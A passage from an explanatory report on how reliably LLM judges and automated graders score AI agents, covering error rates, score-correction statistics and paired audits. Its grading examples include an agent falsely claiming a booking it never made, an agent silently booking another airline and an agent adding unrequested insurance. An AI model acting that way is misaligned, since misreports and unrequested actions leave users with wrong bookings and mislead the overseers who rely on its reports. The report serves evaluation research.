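8. It classifies each failure and identifies the step where it happened.

The process score is the share of the available points that the agent earned, here 0.5. An earlier mistake costs points only once, so an agent that misreads the date doesn't also lose points for each later step that was reasonable given that date. Under the published guidelines, different attempts at this booking would receive these results:

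| Attempt | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fare is $280; agent claims a booking it never submitted | Loses points for the booking | Fail |
| Fare is $280; agent books flight 212 but adds travel insurance | Loses some points | Fail |
| Fare is $280; airline's site is down, so agent books flight 212 through a travel site | Full credit | Pass |
| Fare is $340; agent silently books another airline | Loses points for the substitution | Fail |
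| Fare is $340; agent reports the price and stops | Full credit | Fail |
| The same, but the user had asked to hear if the fare was too high | Full credit | Pass |

If a benchmark publishes only outcomes, the honest agent in the fifth row gets the same score as the one that invented a booking. The guidelines also make an exception for payment, so an agent that stops at the payment page because it lacks permission to pay can pass, as long as it doesn't claim to have finished.

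Rosset and colleagues' tests only partly support their conclusion that the Universal Verifier's lead comes from this design and not from its model. When the Universal Verifier ran entirely on GPT-4o, its FPR on the in-house attempts was 0.36, not far below the WebVoyager judge's 0.45 on the same model. But it rejected only 12% of successes, half as many as the WebVoyager judge. The design therefore helped mostly by preventing wrong rejections, and the near-zero FPR also required a newer model.

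The design is also expensive. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls to language models.

### Thirty-two experiments and an automated researcher

One expert developed the Universal Verifier over three weeks, measuring its agreement with human labels after each of 32 experiments. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from nearly zero to about 0.7. Some of the largest gains came from reading many wrong verdicts and finding what they had in common. For example, the verifier had marked one attempt as a failure because the agent assumed, without checking, that most courses on Coursera can be audited for free. The expert concluded from cases like this that the verifier had to distinguish minor faults from critical failures.

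Rosset and colleagues then had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, try to repeat the expert's work. They deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts, left the program in place, and told the agent the main design principles. In about a day, 5% of the expert's time, the agent reached a kappa of roughly 0.55. The researchers describe this as 70% of expert quality, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The comparison understates the expert's contribution because the agent started with the principles and the program.

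The agent did better at refining the expert's finished version. It had to raise kappa without raising the FPR, and it undid any change that broke this rule. Its most useful change was to give the final step the rubric score and require the verifier to identify a specific critical problem before failing an attempt that had earned at least 95% of the points. It also told the verifier to check whether a reasonable user would find the result useful, which corrected more than ten wrong rejections.

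In these experiments, kappa varied by chance between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa fell, then accepted the same set after measuring this variation. Anyone who tunes a grader should therefore run each version several times and keep some labeled attempts aside for a final test. After any repair, it also makes sense to rerun the battery of work that should fail.

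### Looking at the machine after the run

A machine's stored data can often prove that a file was saved or that a reservation exists, which screenshots can't. After the agent has finished, *VeriCUA* (October 2026) inspects the application to find where the relevant data is, then writes the list of requirements. For each requirement it chooses a check, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses the result to decide what to check next.

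VeriCUA treats the agent's statements as claims, which can suggest where to look but can't show that a requirement was met. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it needs one piece of stored evidence to mark a requirement as met and two separate pieces of contrary evidence to mark it as unmet. If the evidence meets neither standard, it gives no verdict.

The table compares VeriCUA with a judge that only reads the recorded attempt. AndroidWorld is a benchmark of phone tasks. Both graders ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and attempts without a verdict count as failures.

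| Benchmark | Judge's FPR | VeriCUA's FPR | Judge's TPR | VeriCUA's TPR | No verdict from VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 30% |

VeriCUA at least halved the FPR on all three benchmarks, and its TPR fell on only one of them. This is much better than the usual trade-off, in which reducing false positives means rejecting more good work. Access to more evidence seems to explain part of the improvement. On AndroidWorld, letting VeriCUA read stored data as well as the screen raised its TPR without adding false positives.

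The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own graders, which also inspect the machine's state, so some of the agreement may come from both missing the same errors. The method also needs access that outsiders rarely have. A tester can read every file on a simulated phone, but not an airline's reservation database. VeriCUA's lead was smaller when it had only recordings, with 87.2% of the OSReward trajectories judged correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best of the other judges.

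### Fixed checks that reject correct work

Code that checks stored data can be too strict if its author expected only one route or format. Zhu and colleagues found that some of OSWorld's checks relied on web pages that had since changed. The broken checks understated one agent's success rate by 28 points, a larger error than many that lenient graders cause.

Wrong rejections can also distort a comparison between agents. In AgentRewardBench, the data from Lù and colleagues, rule-based graders understated some agents' success rates far more than others'. On WebArena, they gave the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent a success rate of 30.8%, compared with 55.1% from human graders. The Qwen2.5-VL agent's rate fell only from 33.3% to 29.5%, so the Claude agent's lead shrank from about 22 points to about one.

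Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a function name or error message that the task never mentions. As models improve, such tests account for a growing share of their remaining failures, so a benchmark can look unsolved partly because following the instructions isn't enough to pass some of its tests.

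Shi and colleagues describe two cases in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. In one, an agent must schedule a meeting, and a small difference in timing or format earns it zero, the same score as an agent that never tried. In the other, it must find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, but the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored zero on this task while two weaker models got full marks.

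### Combining fixed checks with a judge

A grader can use code for facts that have one right answer and a judge for everything else. Shi and colleagues start with a rubric written by people and turn an item into a fixed check only if code can assess it accurately. A judge grades the remaining items after a human expert has confirmed that it receives all the material it needs. They report that the fixed checks agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This suggests that the checks rarely reject good work, but the figure doesn't cover items the judge had failed.

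They also recommend combining hard requirements with partial credit. If the headline number in a financial report is wrong, the whole report fails, no matter how many other items are right. For flight 212, the hard requirements could be the flight, the date, the passenger, the price limit and no other changes to the database. A judge could then assess whether the agent described the refund rules correctly.

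Each hard requirement gives a grader another chance to reject good work. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks with an average of about six criteria that an attempt must meet. Even a grader that wrongly failed an attempt on each of six criteria only 5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass just 0.95⁶, or 74%, of perfect attempts.

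sudo L7 uses test results only as evidence for a judge, which also reads the transcript and can run the code. The judge can therefore excuse a failure that existed before the agent started. The benchmark applies the criteria's weights after grading, so the judge isn't shown which criteria are decisive, and the benchmark's makers can change the pass rule without regrading. In a study with human labels, three other candidate judges agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other.

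### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the patches. METR stresses that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would, so the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what they can do.

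FrontierCode grades patches by the standards maintainers use to decide whether to merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, wrote 150 tasks with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Other patches earn a weighted score for qualities such as style and readability.

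Several of the checks prevent a specific error:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, which exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did.
- Limits on the files and lines a patch may change catch unrequested work.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's function names and similar details, so a valid solution doesn't fail over wording.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author must try to pass it with an incorrect solution, as a lazy programmer might. The author must then write a correct solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. Many benchmark makers could copy this procedure, since it needs no agents and no large set of labels.

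Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Elsewhere they describe the 81% as a reduction in misclassifications of both kinds, compared with other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections.

In one of their examples, the task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the other lines directly. The program behaved correctly, but the patch failed because it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A user would probably call the task done, but the maintainer wouldn't merge the patch. Failing it is right for a benchmark of mergeable code but would be too strict for one that only measures whether code works.

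Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the first revision, which still grades patches with hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has more projects, more kinds of task and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
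|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The scores fell by 9 to 26 points, and SWE-2 dropped from third place among these models to last. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall came from stricter grading. Cognition could find out by applying the new criteria to old patches.

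### Choosing which errors to accept

No repair stops a grader from both passing bad work and rejecting good work, and the better balance between these errors depends on how the verdicts will be used. The next table compares the example grader from the start of the report with one that has the Universal Verifier's in-house error rates. Both grade 1,000 attempts, of which 300 truly succeeded.

| | Example grader (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.20) | Strict grader (TPR 0.68, FPR 0.01) |
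|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 41% | 21% |
| Successes passed | 270 | 204 |
| Failures passed | 140 | 7 |

For a public score, neither grader is clearly better. The example grader overstates the true 30% by 11 points, the strict one understates it by 9, and they separate success from failure about equally well (J is 0.70 and 0.67). A benchmark maker should look for a high J and for error rates that stay the same across agents, rather than tune a grader until its false passes and false failures cancel, because they would cancel at only one success rate. At a true rate of 60%, the example grader reports 62% and the strict one 41%. People can grade the attempts on which the grader gives no verdict, because counting them all as failures would lower the score.

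The strict grader is usually better for training. If a developer trains an agent on the attempts that passed, the example grader gives it 140 failures to imitate, while the strict grader gives it only 7 but loses 66 successes. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision for this reason. If the grader rejects successes more or less at random, the developer mainly has to collect more attempts. But if it always rejects bookings made through a travel site, the agent learns to avoid a good method. Shi and colleagues add that all-or-nothing verdicts give an agent little to learn from on long tasks, so they keep partial credit alongside the hard requirements.

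Suppose a grader is used for a safety decision, where a pass means that the agent acted safely, and the agent did so in 900 of 1,000 runs. The example grader would miss 20 of the 100 unsafe runs and raise 90 false alarms. The strict grader would miss 1 and raise 288. It would catch 19 more unsafe runs but raise 198 more false alarms, or about ten for each additional unsafe run caught. The strict grader is the better choice if missing an unsafe run is worse than having to review ten safe ones.

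The example grader is better than the strict one when a pass means that a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, because a wrong rejection hides the danger. If the model truly succeeds in 1 of 50 attempts, the strict grader has a 32% chance of missing that success, and the example grader has a 10% chance. The example grader would also pass about ten of the failures, but a person can read the eleven or so passing transcripts and find the real success.

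## Correcting scores and comparing versions

A grader that makes many mistakes can still support a good estimate of an agent's success rate if a tester has measured the grader's TPR and FPR against human labels. The tester can then use those rates to correct the score for the average effect of the grader's errors. Comparing two versions of an agent is harder because the grader may be more lenient toward one version's failures than the other's.

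### Working back from the score

The reported rate q depends on the true success rate p through the formula q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p. Solving it for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after the researchers who published it for screening tests in 1978. For the example grader's score of 41%, the estimate is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30, which is the true rate. If the same grader gave a score of 15%, the formula would give −7%. A negative rate is impossible, so either the agent was unlucky or the error rates don't fit its attempts.

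The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. TPR and FPR are estimates too, and dividing by J (TPR − FPR) magnifies their errors. Lee and colleagues give the standard error as

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J

where n is the number of attempts that the grader judged, m₀ the number of labeled failures and m₁ the number of labeled successes. Suppose the grader has judged 1,000 attempts and people have labeled 200 others, drawn at random from the same agent's runs. They found 140 failures and 60 successes. The three terms under the root are 0.00024, 0.00056 and 0.00014, so the standard error is 0.044 and the 95% interval runs from 21% to 39%. The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, 38% to 44%, but it misses the true rate.

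The FPR contributes the largest of the three terms, so labeling more failures would help more than running more attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten successes and ten failures first, then using the results to divide the rest of the budget between the two. For the example grader, their rule means labeling about twice as many failures as successes.

In a test of the correction on a simulated judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true success rate, except at a few rates where the errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They were just as reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most competing models.

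### Correcting the average error

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without using the error rates. The grader judges every attempt, and people label a random sample. The tester subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the grader's, then subtracts the difference from the grader's score on the remaining attempts. In the example, the grader passes 82 of the 200 labeled attempts and people pass 60, so the grader overstates success by 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from its 41% score on the other 1,000 attempts gives a corrected score of 30%.

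Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how good the predictions are. But a bad grader can make the interval wider than the labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (pass rate on unlabeled attempts) + average of (label − λ × verdict) on labeled attempts

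Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the grader is biased. The best weight for the example grader is about 0.5. The table compares the methods on the same 200 labels and 1,000 other attempts.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
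|---|---|---|
| Grader's score, uncorrected | 41% | ± 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ± 8.6 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 30% | ± 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 30% | ± 6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 30% | ± 5.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse than the labels alone because it uses the labels only to measure the grader and ignores how many of the labeled attempts succeeded. It can still do better if the grader is accurate enough. The formula from Lee and colleagues implies that a grader equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

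Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it can use error rates measured on one agent to correct another's score, if the rates are the same for both. Suppose a second agent succeeds 60% of the time and the example grader's error rates don't change. The agent scores 62%, and Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 60%. Subtracting the grader's average error on the first agent, 11 points, would give 51%, because the average error depends on how often the agent succeeds. Prediction-powered inference relies on this average error, so it needs labels from the agent whose score it corrects.

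The labels must also be a fair sample that nobody has used to develop the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing prices to show that reusing a model's training data for the correction makes the intervals too narrow. A team would make the same mistake if it tuned its judge's prompt on 200 labeled attempts and then used those labels to correct scores. If annotators skip the attempts they find hardest to judge, every method in the table can give biased results, including the one that uses only the labels.

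### How many labels a judge can save

With λ = 0.5, the 200 labels in the example are as informative as about 310 labels used alone. Unlimited grader verdicts would raise that to about 350. Verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. For the example grader, ρ is 0.65, so the maximum multiplier is 1.7.

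Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the multiplier can't exceed two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so no unbiased correction can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. To see why, suppose a strong agent succeeds on 90% of 1,000 attempts and a judge grades 85% of them correctly. The judge makes 150 errors, but there are only 100 failures, so its verdicts are weak evidence of which attempts failed.

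In experiments with exam questions and chat replies, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. They exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies when judges evaluate new models that may be better than they are, which is the use many people most hope for. It doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the agent, as is common on hard tasks or when the grader can query the reservation database.

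### How leniency shrinks a difference

If the grader's error rates are the same for two agents, the FPR cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the example grader only shrinks a ten-point gain to seven. The better agent still scores higher, but the developer needs about 2.2 times as many attempts to detect the smaller gain.

The benchmark's own judge similarly narrowed the gap between two agents in the WebVoyager attempts that Rosset and colleagues regraded. The agent running on GPT-5 led Fara-7B by 16 points under that judge (90.6% to 74.6%) and by 33 points under the Universal Verifier (71.0% to 37.9%).

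The reference in this comparison is another model, so 33 points isn't necessarily the true gap. Correcting for the Universal Verifier's measured error rates doesn't give the true gap either. On Fara-7B's attempts at other tasks, the verifier had a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.01. Correcting the GPT-5 agent's score with these rates gives (0.71 − 0.01) / 0.67, or 104%, which is impossible. The verifier's error rates must have been different on the GPT-5 agent's WebVoyager attempts.

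### When the error rates change

Suppose a new version of the booking agent still succeeds 30% of the time, but the grader passes 30% of its failures instead of 20%. The new version scores 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.48, seven points more than the old one. A developer who corrects this score with the old error rates gets (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40, which increases the false gain from seven points to ten. The developer needs the new version's own error rates to get the right answer, (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.30.

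Using the old rates makes the error worse because the correction divides the whole gain by J, including the part that came from the grader. With a J of 0.25, the same seven points would become 28.

A change in leniency can also hide a decline. If the new version succeeds only 25% of the time and the grader passes 25% of its failures, its score is still slightly above 41%.

Li gives a formula that separates the two effects:

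difference in scores = J(old) × true difference + (change in TPR) × p(new) + (change in FPR) × (1 − p(new))

The first term is the shrinkage, and the other two come from the change in error rates. Rosset and colleagues regraded attempts on three benchmarks, so the effects can be compared. The table treats Fara-7B as the old agent, the GPT-5 agent as the new one and the Universal Verifier's verdicts as true. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, so their sum only approximates the native grader's gap.

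| Benchmark | Gap, native grader | Gap, Universal Verifier | Gap after shrinkage | Added by changed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 16.0 | 33.1 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 29.8 | 32.8 | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| WebTailBench | 22.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 13.2 |

On all three benchmarks, the native grader passed a larger share of the GPT-5 agent's failures than of Fara-7B's. This had little effect on WebVoyager, where the GPT-5 agent had few failures, and the native grader still narrowed the gap between the two agents' scores. On WebTailBench, the GPT-5 agent had many failures, and the native grader passed 49% of them, compared with 25% of Fara-7B's. As a result, the gap was wider under the native grader than under the Universal Verifier. A developer therefore can't assume that a lenient grader understates the difference between two agents.

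*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can fail badly on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
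| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was actually ahead, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with unwarranted confidence. Using separate error rates for each model avoided that false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

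Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on a correction. In biology, those figures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were nearly tied. Sharing error rates therefore requires similar values of J, but similar values alone don't justify it.

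### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li's study, from September 2026, tests whether a judge's verdicts can show a developer that a new version of an agent is better. The 35 submissions all used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work through a command line. Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of related versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Li gave three judges each issue and patch but not the test results. For each pair, Li then compared the difference each judge found between the versions with the difference in the share of issues whose patches passed the tests.

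The judges were more lenient toward agents with higher success rates, with a rank correlation between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on the judge. After submitting the paper, Li repeated the analysis on eight submissions built with OpenHands, another framework for coding agents, and the average correlation was 0.94. This shows that the pattern isn't limited to one framework, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds for new tasks, because the analysis used the same 250 issues.

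Across the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judged difference was off by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 11.6. These errors are large for comparing versions, since half of the real differences were smaller than five points. The errors also favored the newer version, by 2.8 points on average. In one case, a developer's change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort and software changed the tested success rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but scores from two of the judges showed clear gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

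In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in 3 it missed one that the tests found. Six of the eight upgrades still had positive test results, so the disagreements don't prove that the eight were worthless. They also don't show differential error on their own, because in Li's simulations, judges with constant error rates disagreed with the tests even more often, mainly because shrinkage hid real gains.

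Correcting each new version's score with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of the 60 cases. The average error grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points:

| Judge | Median FPR | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

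Much of the damage occurred because these judges were poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Their median J on the version pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly three to five. Some of those errors were ordinary sampling noise. In simulations with constant error rates, using the old rates still increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the actual results. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before finishing. On the patches it graded, the old rates raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the danger depends heavily on the judge.

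The study also casts doubt on near misses as a general explanation of leniency. Judges of code accepted far fewer failed patches on issues that most other agents had solved. Li had expected them to accept more, like judges of web tasks.

Li is the study's only author, and the code and individual verdicts are private. GPT-6 Sol, one of the three judges, also helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing. The most important limitation is that the reference labels come from tests, which can reject correct patches. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. These disputes weren't more common for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, who hadn't labeled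 any when the current version of the paper appeared.

### A judge that picked the worse agent

The clearest reversal in Li's study comes from customer service. Two agents, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted τ-bench's retail tasks four times each. The benchmark's database check put GPT-4o's success rate 9 points lower. Three judges also rated it worse, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

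Under the company's policy, agents must not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful retail conversation, while GPT-4o broke it about once every two conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the judge's prompt required agents to follow the policy. Some of the rejections were therefore correct under the prompt, so the developer had to decide whether the rule mattered before using either result to guide a release.

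Averaging the four judges' stated probabilities reduced the error in the comparison to about one point, because their biases were in different directions. On the coding tasks, the three judges tended to be wrong in the same direction, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, no better than a typical single judge.

### Why rankings often survive

A grader with these failures can still rank systems well overall. Li's three judges put the 35 coding agents in nearly the right order, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Each judge's ranking therefore matched the test-based ranking on roughly 86% to 90% of pairs. On AgentRewardBench, the judged difference had the wrong sign in only 4 of 90 comparisons. Shahidi and colleagues also found that changing the grader's model changed the scores but not the ranking.

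The agents in such rankings often differ by tens of points. Changed error rates can reverse an order only if their effect exceeds J times the true difference, which is unlikely when the difference is large. Greater leniency toward stronger agents also tends to exaggerate a real lead rather than reverse it. Neither point applies to successive versions of one agent. Their scores are usually close, and the new version may have changed in exactly the ways that affect the judge.

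High agreement with human labels doesn't remove the risk. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right 83% of the time could, in the worst case, overstate one agent's success rate by 17 points and understate another's by 17, reversing a true difference of almost 34 points. They also describe a realistic case in which a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. A model that correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, is marked wrong on those. Among such models, the best one gets the lowest score. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

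### Running a paired audit

When two versions are close, the safest way to compare them is to label both versions' current outputs on the same tasks. Li recommends such a paired audit for release decisions. In practice, it could work as follows:

1. Decide how large a gain would justify the release.
2. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark.
3. Collect both versions' attempts at each task under the same conditions.
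4. Label every attempt by the same standard, using tests, a database check, or annotators who don't know which version produced it or what the judge decided.
5. Give each task +1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise.
6. Average these values and calculate a confidence interval.
7. Publish the judge's TPR and FPR for each version alongside the result.

Suppose the audit covers 200 tasks. The new version alone succeeds on 30 of them, and the old version alone succeeds on 20. The estimated gain is (30 − 20) / 200, or 5 points. The variance of the task values is 50/200 − 0.05² = 0.2475, so the standard error is √(0.2475 / 200) = 0.035 and the interval runs from about −2 to +12 points. The new version is probably better, but 200 tasks aren't enough to establish that. If the new version's overall success rate is 65% and the old version's is 60%, drawing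 separate tasks for each would give a wider interval, about −4 to +14 points, because some of the difference could come from one version getting easier tasks.

The judge can narrow the interval if it grades both versions on every task in the benchmark. The tester then applies PPI++ to the differences between the versions on each task instead of to the individual verdicts. The gain is small for close versions, because they succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, and only the other tasks help measure the difference. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, using the judge made the interval about 5% narrower than using the labels alone. Without a tuned weight, using the judge made the interval a third wider. Labeling more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed didn't help either.

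When Li tuned the weight on an audit of only 20 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks and computing the intervals with Student's t distribution, which makes them slightly wider for small samples.

Detecting a small gain requires auditing many more tasks. Suppose two versions' results differ on a quarter of the tasks, the new version is five points better overall, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this. If only the difference on the benchmark's own 300 tasks matters, Li calculates that the audit needs 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. To show that the new version will be better on future tasks of the same kind, the audit needs 778 tasks without the judge and 613 with it. Most agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than that. Detecting a ten-point gain would take only about 190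 tasks without a judge.

A developer who can't audit every change can use the judge to choose which ones to audit. To see how fragile a judged gain is, the developer can divide it by the new version's failure rate. The result is the rise in FPR that would produce the whole gain if nothing else had changed. For a gain of seven points and a failure rate of 70%, that rise is ten points, which is small compared with the range Li found between agents. A gain of that size therefore needs labels to confirm it.

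Some teams regularly regrade an old set of labeled attempts, which shows whether the judge has changed. But this can't show whether the judge wrongly passes a larger share of the new version's failures than of the old version's, because the old set doesn't include the new version's attempts.
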